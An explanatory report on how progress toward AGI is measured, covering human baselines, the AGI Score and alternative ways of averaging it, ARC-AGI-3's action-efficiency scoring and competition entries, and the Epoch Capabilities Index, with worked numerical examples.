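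Fewer people finish a game's later levels. In bp35, six people completed the eighth level and two completed the ninth and last. The baseline for the last level is the slower of those two. The old rule would have chosen the same person, because the second-best and the upper median are the same when there are two or three finishers.

Leaving out the people who failed makes the baseline harder to beat, so a machine's success is more impressive. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels in one of ARC Prize's two standard set-ups, and a comparison with everyone who tried would have favoured it even more. Other benchmarks include everyone. For AI GameStore, another set of games, *VISTA* uses the median score of all participants who played each game.

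### Standards for human baselines

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues published recommendations for human baselines and a review of existing ones. According to Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, the review found that many studies used small or convenience samples, gave people and models different sets of questions, or did not report the uncertainty in their results.

Kang and colleagues found similar gaps when they examined 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies may have been more careful than the reports suggest, but that readers cannot check this.

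McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, draw on Wei's recommendations in a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Their requirements for human baselines would suit most other tests as well. A full report gives:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- the people's results, with a margin of error
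- any differences between the people's test and the model's, such as a shorter version for people
- how much time people had and how much they used, which tools they could use, and what motivated them to do well

A report that compares a model with "experts" must specify their fields and experience. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, microbiologists score 71.2% on one biological topic and 58.3% on another. A model that scored 65% on both would do worse than these experts on the first topic and better on the second.

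If the people tested don't try hard, the human baseline will be too low. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low baseline overstates the risk from a model. In a test of general intelligence, it could lead people to announce too early that machines have caught up with humans.

Researchers should ideally choose the number of participants with a power calculation, which estimates how many people they need to detect a difference of a given size. For example, if a system outscores 55% of a population, a tester needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual level of statistical significance, that the system is above the median. The ARC-AGI-3 study is unusually large for an AI benchmark and reports most of what McCaslin and colleagues ask for, but only about ten of its nearly 500 participants tried each game.

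## Combining ability scores into one number

Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities and publish both the individual results and their sum, the AGI Score. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
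| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. Of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked, ten were for storing new memories.

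### How a grader awards the points

Anyone may grade a system by hand. The ten points for on-the-spot reasoning show how this works.

| Narrow ability | Points | Main requirement | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on a set of logic questions | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Pattern puzzles, with up to 2 points for a version in words and 2 for a version in images | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Human-level accuracy on two tests of what characters know and believe | 2 |
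| Planning | 1 | 90% on two planning benchmarks | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors when sorting cards by a rule that changes | 0 |

The pattern puzzles are Raven's Progressive Matrices, grids of shapes with one shape missing. The grader works out where the system would rank among people. Below the 50th percentile it gets nothing, from the 50th up to the 90th it gets one point, and from the 90th it gets two. GPT-5's two points probably came from the version in words. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that models did worse than most people on the images, while the best models beat most people when they read descriptions of the same puzzles. (Khoja is also a co-author of the framework.)

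Only one person in ten reaches the 90th percentile, so most people would lose points here too. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. They give no score for an actual person, so readers can't tell how far GPT-5's 57% is below what an ordinary graduate would get.

Many of the rules have sharp thresholds. A system earns two of the four points for visual perception if it is proficient at one of five tasks, such as captioning images, and the other two only if it is proficient at all five. It earns the four points for not making things up only if it gives invented answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. GPT-5 did so on more than 30%, according to Khoja and Hiscott, and would still have missed the threshold at 6%.

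A system gets the two points for visual reasoning only if it scores over 80% on each of five benchmarks. On part of one of these benchmarks, Khoja and Hiscott report scores of 43.8% for GPT-4o (a 2024 model), 70.8% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for people. GPT-5 had closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people, but it received neither point. The total score can therefore stay the same while systems improve, then rise by several points at once.

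Some scores are also capped. A system proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology gets full marks for science, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for a decent grasp of science rather than knowledge of every subject.

### The missing point and the missing models

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Its summary table listed five points for working memory, but the points in its detailed table add up to four: two for text, none for sound, one for images and one for combining them. The revised total of 57%, which also appears on Hendrycks and colleagues' project page, matches the detailed table. The change looks like a corrected sum rather than a new result, but both totals are still in circulation.

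In August 2026 the project page still listed AGI Scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody else seems to have published a full AGI Score for a 2026 model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) instead lists separate test results for OpenAI's Astra, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems) and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer). It adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

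These results can't be converted directly into points. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so Astra's FrontierMath result could not have raised the total. Any increase would have to come from abilities such as memory, vision and speed, and someone would have to test those.

### How a sum hides a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total "could be misleading". They describe a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage. It would have a form of amnesia, forgetting every user, project and correction at the end of each session. A system that scored 90% on every ability would have the same total but suit very different jobs.

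When ability scores are added, a point for transcribing speech makes up for a point lost on remembering yesterday's conversation. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. If that comparison is right, the scores should not be added.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this objection and proposes a different calculation. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable penalty for unevenness:

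M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, each as a percentage of full marks.
- p is the exponent, which determines how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one.
- At p = 1, M is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean.
- At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so M is defined as the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.
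- At p = −1, M is the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/s for every score.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

If a system is scored on two abilities and gets 80% on one and 20% on the other, the arithmetic mean of its scores is 50%, the geometric mean is 40% and the harmonic mean is 32%. If it scored 50% on both, all three means would be 50%.

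Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too generous and the harmonic mean too harsh, and so averages M over every p from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean). This average is the area under the curve of M against p, divided by 2, the width of the range. Using the first version's scores, Fourati gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, compared with arithmetic means of 58% and 27%.

### What a zero does to the average

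A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, because that mean multiplies the scores together. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids both problems by replacing every zero with one millionth of full marks, which can stand for the smallest ability a test could detect.

The effect is clearest when only memory storage changes in GPT-5's revised scores. One point for storage is a score of 10% on that ability.

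| Points for storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% | 37% | 48% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 49% | 54% |

The ten scores in the middle row are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 10, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They add up to 580, so their arithmetic mean is 58%. Their reciprocals add up to about 0.270, and dividing ten by that sum gives a harmonic mean of about 37%.

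The first point of storage more than doubles the area, while the next two add only six percentage points. A system can earn that first point with one kind of task, such as repeating a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Gaining this ability would be a real improvement on GPT-5, but it is hard to believe that it would double a system's general intelligence. Fourati similarly simulates raising storage from 0% to 30%, and takes the large increase as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest ability can greatly improve overall coherence. The table suggests that most of the increase comes from storage no longer being zero.

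The size of the jump also depends on the number that replaces the zero. Using 1% of full marks instead of a millionth would raise GPT-5's result by about half, from 24% to about 36%. The choice is arbitrary, because no test of memory is precise enough to distinguish an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%.

Fourati offers some outside support for the lower number. One version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and another scored about 10%, both closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the harder replacement for BIG-Bench Hard. But a model's score depends on how hard the questions are, and both benchmarks were designed to be hard. An easier benchmark would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

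Harsh averages can also give great weight to trivial differences. Fourati applies the method to 17 benchmarks that Google used to compare four models from 2025. GPT-5.1 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of the 17 and had the higher arithmetic mean, by 58% to 57%. Its harmonic mean was lower, at 11% compared with 17%, partly because it got 3.5% on a test of reading computer screens, on which Sonnet got 36.2%. A gap of only 0.6 points on a very hard mathematics contest, on which GPT-5.1 got 1.0% and Sonnet 1.6%, contributed even more to the difference in harmonic means.

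The same problem appears when Fourati averages the narrow abilities inside each broad one. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% with a geometric mean that keeps the framework's weights, and to 5% with one that ignores them. The cause is a single zero, for sorting cards by a changing rule. A longer list of narrow abilities gives a system more chances to score zero on one, so the result of a strict average partly depends on how finely the list is divided.

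Fourati's objection to the sum is still sound. Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the job. A system that can't store memories may be useless as an assistant on a year-long project, but it can check a single letter just as well without them. No value of p is right for both jobs. To justify a particular value, someone would have to show that it predicts how well systems do real work, and nobody has yet done so.

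### Equal weights and their alternatives

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally because they want to reward breadth and don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. They add that other weightings could be reasonable.

Equal weights are simple, and a grader can't adjust them afterwards to favour a particular model. But they aren't fully neutral, because the result depends on what counts as one ability. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), older versions of CHC theory treated memory storage and retrieval as a single factor. Keeping them together would halve the weight of the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics could also count as one ability, since people learn all three at school.

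| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities, equally weighted | 27% | 57% |
| Storage and retrieval merged into one ability | 28% | 61% |
| Memory storage counted twice | 25% | 52% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged into one ability | 19% | 47% |
| Six "core" abilities only | 33% | 57% |

The last row averages only the six abilities listed in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which leaves out mathematics, vision, hearing and speed. The paper proposes using this average as a requirement in a separate scale of how autonomously a system can work. GPT-5's total stays the same, but GPT-4's rises by six points, so GPT-5's lead shrinks from 30 points to 23.

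The framework weights the abilities equally, but not the skills within them. Transcribing speech is worth four points, as much as deduction, planning and adaptation combined. The quality of a system's voice is worth three points and planning only one. Hendrycks and colleagues explain some of these choices. For example, they give visual working memory extra weight because other parts of the framework already test working memory for text and sound. Even so, a speech company and a robotics company would probably have divided the points differently.

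Aguilera Briones argues that the weights and the method of combining scores need to be disclosed because they are still discretionary, even though the underlying theory wasn't written to judge AI. The framework discloses both, so anyone can recalculate the total, as in the table above.

A system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100% under every weighting and every one of Fourati's averages. For systems that fall short of this, the choice of weighting and average affects how close to AGI they seem, which is what most people use the number to judge.

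### Publishing the profile

Because of the amnesia case, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a system's cognitive profile (its results on each ability) as well as the total. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also build their framework around a profile. Fourati likewise accepts that no single number, including the area under the curve, can fully capture general intelligence.

A profile of separate scores is more useful than a single number to someone choosing a system for a job, because they can look up the abilities the job requires. Readers can sometimes rank systems from their profiles without weighting the abilities. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks higher under any weighting that gives some weight to an ability where it improved. But if each of two systems is better at something, readers have to decide which abilities matter more before they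 can rank the systems.

Each of the ten ability scores is itself a total, so it can obscure a gap within that ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly, and none of the four for avoiding invented facts. Their total for memory retrieval, four out of ten, looks like a moderate weakness and doesn't show the zero. It helps to check the narrow abilities behind a score, at least when the score is neither very high nor very low.

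Even people who know the drawbacks of total scores quote them. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", but their article's subtitle describes AI as "already halfway to AGI", and the article ends with a forecast of the total score. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on a repost of the article, Khoja reported more confidence in this forecast because of newer models, but gave no new score.

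A single total lets researchers forecast when a system will cross one threshold, instead of making a separate forecast for each of ten abilities. Setting the threshold at 95% also makes this total less misleading than most. Each ability is worth ten points and a system can lose at most five overall, so it must get at least half marks on every ability. The system with amnesia would fall short.

Some points in the total are harder to earn than others, so the total does not show how much of the work is done. It rose by about a point a month between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at that rate it would reach 95% in late 2028. But Khoja and Hiscott expect that ordinary engineering will close most of the remaining gaps, while memory storage will need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. They based this forecast on an assessment of each ability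 and could not have made it from the two totals alone.

Other numbers have even less basis. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that three OpenAI executives each gave a different answer about progress towards AGI, one of which was 80%. Without a list of abilities, a marking scheme and a set of weights, nobody can check a figure like that or know what the other 20% consists of.

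## Scoring how efficiently a system learns

A cognitive profile shows what a system can do when it is tested, but gives little idea of how quickly it could learn something its developers never prepared it for. Chollet uses "intelligence" to mean this speed of learning. The ARC-AGI series tries to measure it with puzzles and games that the test taker has never seen.

### From grid puzzles to games

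In one public puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, a few examples show green lines on a black grid before and after a change. Every black cell that the green lines fully enclose turns yellow, and nothing else changes. The test taker has to work out this rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. Other puzzles have different rules, so memorised answers don't help.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format, but each puzzle requires more steps of reasoning. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* puts the average person's score at 60%.

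In both versions, the test taker has all the evidence from the start. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games in which players have to find the evidence themselves. In the game LS20, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few controls. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and don't include the rules. The player can discover by experimenting that it is carrying a symbol, that some markers rotate the symbol or change its colour, and that the symbol has to match a target. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that assumed the stations were reusable, went back to an empty one and ran out of energy.

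LS20 involves all four of the components that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test:

- Exploration means acting to get information, such as touching a marker to see what it does.
- Modelling means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- Goal-setting means working out what to aim for, since nobody mentions the target.
- Planning and execution means finding a route that uses little enough energy, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

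The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Each has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction. Someone pressing keys at random would complete the first level of LS20 about once in 355 attempts, but later levels had to remain unsolved after a million random actions. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

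There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private games through the providers' interfaces, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the fully private games for its competition. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones because the foundation believes that models had learned what ARC-AGI-1 and 2 puzzles look like. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt represented colours only as numbers and did not explain the code, but the model's reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta.

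### Calculating the score

ARC-AGI-3 uses a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). An action is anything a player does that affects the game, while reasoning and running code are free. The score for one level is:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

- h is the human baseline, the upper-median number of actions among the people who completed the level.
- a is the number of actions the system took.
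- S is 0 if the system did not complete the level.

A system that needs exactly as many actions as the baseline scores 100%. One that needs twice as many scores (1/2)², or 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. (The equation in the technical report also squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%. The report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum.)

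The score for a game of n levels is:

E = min(C, (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n))

Each level's weight equals its number, so the easy first level counts least. C is the total weight of the completed levels divided by the total weight of all levels. The total RHAE is the unweighted average of the game scores.

A game with three levels is short enough to work out by hand.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score |
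|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped, from 156%) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 115 + 50 + 0 = 165, and dividing by the total weight of 6 gives 27.5%. The system completed levels with a combined weight of 3 out of 6, so C is 50% and does not change the score. If the system had finished level 2 in 16 actions, it would have earned 115% there too, and the average would have been 57.5%, which C would have reduced to a game score of 50%. Finishing level 3 in 80 actions, twice the baseline, would have raised the original 27.5% to 40%.

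In April 2026, ARC Prize raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, which lets strong levels make up for a weak one. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not score 100% overall, however well they did on the others. In the example, a system that earned 115% on levels 1 and 3 could now take 23 actions on level 2, three more than the baseline, and still score 100%. ARC Prize nevertheless describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level.

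To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow solution would earn less than 4% anyway. This is true of the level itself, but a model stopped on level 2 also cannot play the later levels, which carry more weight.

### Whether to square the ratio

The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human efficiency from clearly worse performance. A plain ratio would give half marks to a system that used twice as many actions as people. In a Hacker News discussion, François Chollet added that the metric is meant to discount brute force. He called it "pretty standard" because it is based on Success weighted by Path Length, a measure from robot navigation. That measure also scores efficiency, but it uses the ratio of the shortest path to the robot's path without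 squaring it.

Squaring can change which of two systems scores higher over several levels, though not on any single level. Suppose all levels have equal weight, and system A takes 1.5 times the human number of actions on each of them. System B matches people on half the levels and takes four times as many actions on the rest. With a plain ratio, A scores 67% and B scores 63%. With the square, A scores 44% and B scores 53%.

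B isn't clearly the better learner. Squaring makes sense if B's bad levels and A's slightly slow ones both show a failure to understand the game, since B at least understood half of it. But a system may also take 1.5 times as many actions because it checks its ideas more carefully. People vary this much too. If the baseline is 50 actions, a person who takes 90 scores only 31%. momom2 complains that the metric penalizes anything below human level and leaves little room to measure anything above it. The first half of this complaint is fair, and it applies to people as well as machines. Publishing the share of levels completed and the median number of actions alongside RHAE would let readers judge for themselves.

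OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI wanted to explain a low score for its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it based the estimate on ARC Prize's published game logs, so others can check it. The average is far below 100% because it includes people who finished slowly and people who gave up, whom the baseline excludes.

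"Human level" could therefore mean 48% on these games, the average tester's score, or 100%. A system that scores 100% is about as efficient as a typical successful player on every level of every game, which hardly any individual would manage. A system that scores 60% on the public games learns them better than the average tester did. OpenAI measured 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its preferred settings, about ten points below the average tester and sixty below 100%.

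### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which appears to list each model's best result across the foundation's set-ups.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
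| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of September's jump came from software that let the model keep its earlier reasoning. Without it, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still twice the best score from July.

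Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on the static puzzles but are 70 points apart on the games, so the two benchmarks do not simply measure the same thing. A model can be good at finding a rule in examples it is given but bad at exploring to find its own.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines learned to finish the games. In one set-up, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and which mechanisms to lengthen or shorten, in order. If the best models now either understand or fail most levels, whether the score uses a plain or a squared ratio matters less for them than it did in the spring.

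RHAE measures how much a system interacts with a game, but not how much computing it does or what it knew beforehand. Astra's highest-scoring run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, compared with about $13 plus bonuses for a human tester. Prior knowledge matters in Chollet's definition of intelligence, but the benchmark's only control for it is that every game is meant to be new.

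### Systems that run offline

ARC Prize also holds an annual competition on Kaggle. Entrants' systems run on limited hardware without internet access, so they can't call a large commercial model. Winners must publish their code. In 2020, the winner got about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2025, the winning team, NVARC, reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small language model that it trained on artificial puzzles in advance and then trained further during the test.

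The 2026 results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%. Four teams passed 85%, the grand prize threshold, which nobody had reached in earlier years. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% and came second on ARC-AGI-2, while Fields Model came second on ARC-AGI-3. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

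Some of the strongest offline systems now write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two tracks' public leaderboards, which do not decide the prizes. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the competition's hardware. For a grid puzzle, several agents separately write programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the games, agents test ideas with short series of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files. The system learns about each game only through these files and its current context, and never trains on the test games.

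Tufa Labs had already won a prize in June with an agent called The Duck, which used a much smaller open model. The agent could write and run Python code at any point, and it discarded its oldest messages so that it could keep playing. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the agent worse, and attributed its progress to better models and the ability to process images.

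Finishing levels is still the main difficulty for some of these systems. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes SARBLOH, an offline agent that completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. On the median completed level, it needed 23% fewer actions than the baseline. Its average score was only 59.4%, because efficient play on completed levels can't make up for unfinished ones.

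### Whether search, programs and extra training count

A system could score highly because it learned each game or because somebody prepared it for games of that kind. Search is the oldest example of this problem. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. AlexNot does find new rules from a few examples, but its designers supplied the pattern-matchers that guide the search.

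ARC-AGI-3 counts every move a system makes in a game, so trying moves at random lowers its score. Moves tried inside a program that imitates the game don't count, but the system first has to learn how the game works. Zeng and colleagues' software, Schema, makes a model write a program that predicts the result of each action, check it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. As soon as a prediction fails, Schema stops the plan and the model can revise the program. On the public games, Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% to 99.2%.

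To see which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues tested a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten public games with the longest human baselines. It scored 72.9% with all of Schema, 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of code, and 52.4% without the check after each action. On one level of the game CN04, where pieces must fit together without overlapping, it took 279 actions with the rules in code and 1,219 with the rules in prose.

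Stronger models may not need this help. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared agents that had to maintain a working model of the game in code with agents that could describe it in text and still run short pieces of code. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text version completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov warns that this shows only that the public games have become too easy, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out after they did. High public scores are weak evidence in any case, since a program published by the foundation gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

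Chollet and the foundation judge such methods by whether the model or a person did the adapting. They define general intelligence as the ability to handle problems for which nobody specifically designed or trained the system. A model that chooses on its own to write a program or search for a plan gets full credit. If a person builds a strategy for ARC-AGI-3 into the software, the score partly reflects "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" it. The foundation's main evidence is a harness that researchers at Duke University developed using three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35.

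They treat training in the same way. ARC-AGI should measure the ability to learn from a new puzzle's own examples during the test, and training beforehand on a huge number of similar puzzles reduces the need for that learning. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The official leaderboard therefore leaves out systems built specifically for the games. The Kaggle competition allows them, so Chen's 91.25% shows that a specialised system can solve these puzzles on modest hardware, but it doesn't show that the system could learn something unrelated.

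This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. The foundation can exclude a specialised harness, but it can't see what a company trained its model on or which tools the company runs behind its interface. If OpenAI or Google had trained a model on thousands of imitation games, it would still look general-purpose. The private games reduce this risk only as far as they differ from any imitations.

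Results on unrelated games make it unlikely that GPT-6 Astra had merely learned the style of ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, presents its games as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols with hidden rules. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at its highest effort without Schema, and all 21 with it. MazeBench has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to find. With Schema, Astra found 33 gems in about 28,000 actions, compared with a median of 29 for the 50 best human players, who averaged about 66,000 actions.

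All of these tests are still games. ARC Prize acknowledges that the mechanics and goals in ARC-AGI-3 are fixed and that the same action always has the same effect, unlike in much of the real world. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

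## Putting different tests on one scale

The winning entries on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 both scored under 25%. The second test was much harder, so plotting these results as one series would make it look as if AI had barely improved in five years.

A single test can't rank models that all score near 0% or near 100% on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) notes that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, o1 and o3 would both score close to 100%. To compare models released years apart, researchers need a measure of difficulty that applies across tests. They have derived such measures from the models' own scores, from ratings of what each question requires, and from the time people take to complete the tasks.

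### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time, using a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- P is the chance of a correct answer or, for a whole test, the expected score.
- C is the test taker's ability.
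- D is the difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When C equals D, P is 50%.
- α is the slope, which determines how quickly P rises as ability passes difficulty.

Suppose an old model and a new model both take an easy test and a hard test, and both tests have a slope of 1. A model's ability minus a test's difficulty then equals the log-odds of the model's score P on that test, ln(P / (1 − P)).

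| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% (log-odds 0) | 12% (log-odds −2) |
| New model | 88% (log-odds 2) | 27% (log-odds −1) |

The new model leads by 2 units on the easy test and 1 unit on the hard test, or 1.5 on average. The hard test is 2 units harder for the old model and 3 units harder for the new one, or 2.5 on average. Only differences matter, so the tester can set the easy test's difficulty to 0. The best compromise puts the old model at 0.25, the new model at 1.75 and the hard test at 2.5. These values predict that the old model will score 56% on the easy test and 10% on the hard test, and that the new one will score 85% and 32%. The predictions don't match the real scores exactly because the new model's lead differs between the tests, and a single ability number for each model can't account for that.

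The method also works with gaps in the table. If nobody had given the old model the hard test, the other three scores would put the old model at 0, the new model at 2 and the hard test at 3. The formula would then predict 5% for the missing score. The true score was 12%, so a comparison that depends on only one shared test or model can be far off.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues applied this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. Their software adjusts every ability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Three of the five authors work at the research organisation Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

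One method for putting different tests on one scale uses each model's average score on each benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information.

Over the several years that the resulting scale covers, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress seemed to speed up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. This is only modest evidence of an acceleration, because the same procedure falsely detected one in 38% of simulated histories in which progress was steady.

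Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has no maximum and no score that marks AGI.

A point on the index has no meaning by itself, but we can convert it into expected scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

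On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Later that month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two. Hong tested both on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

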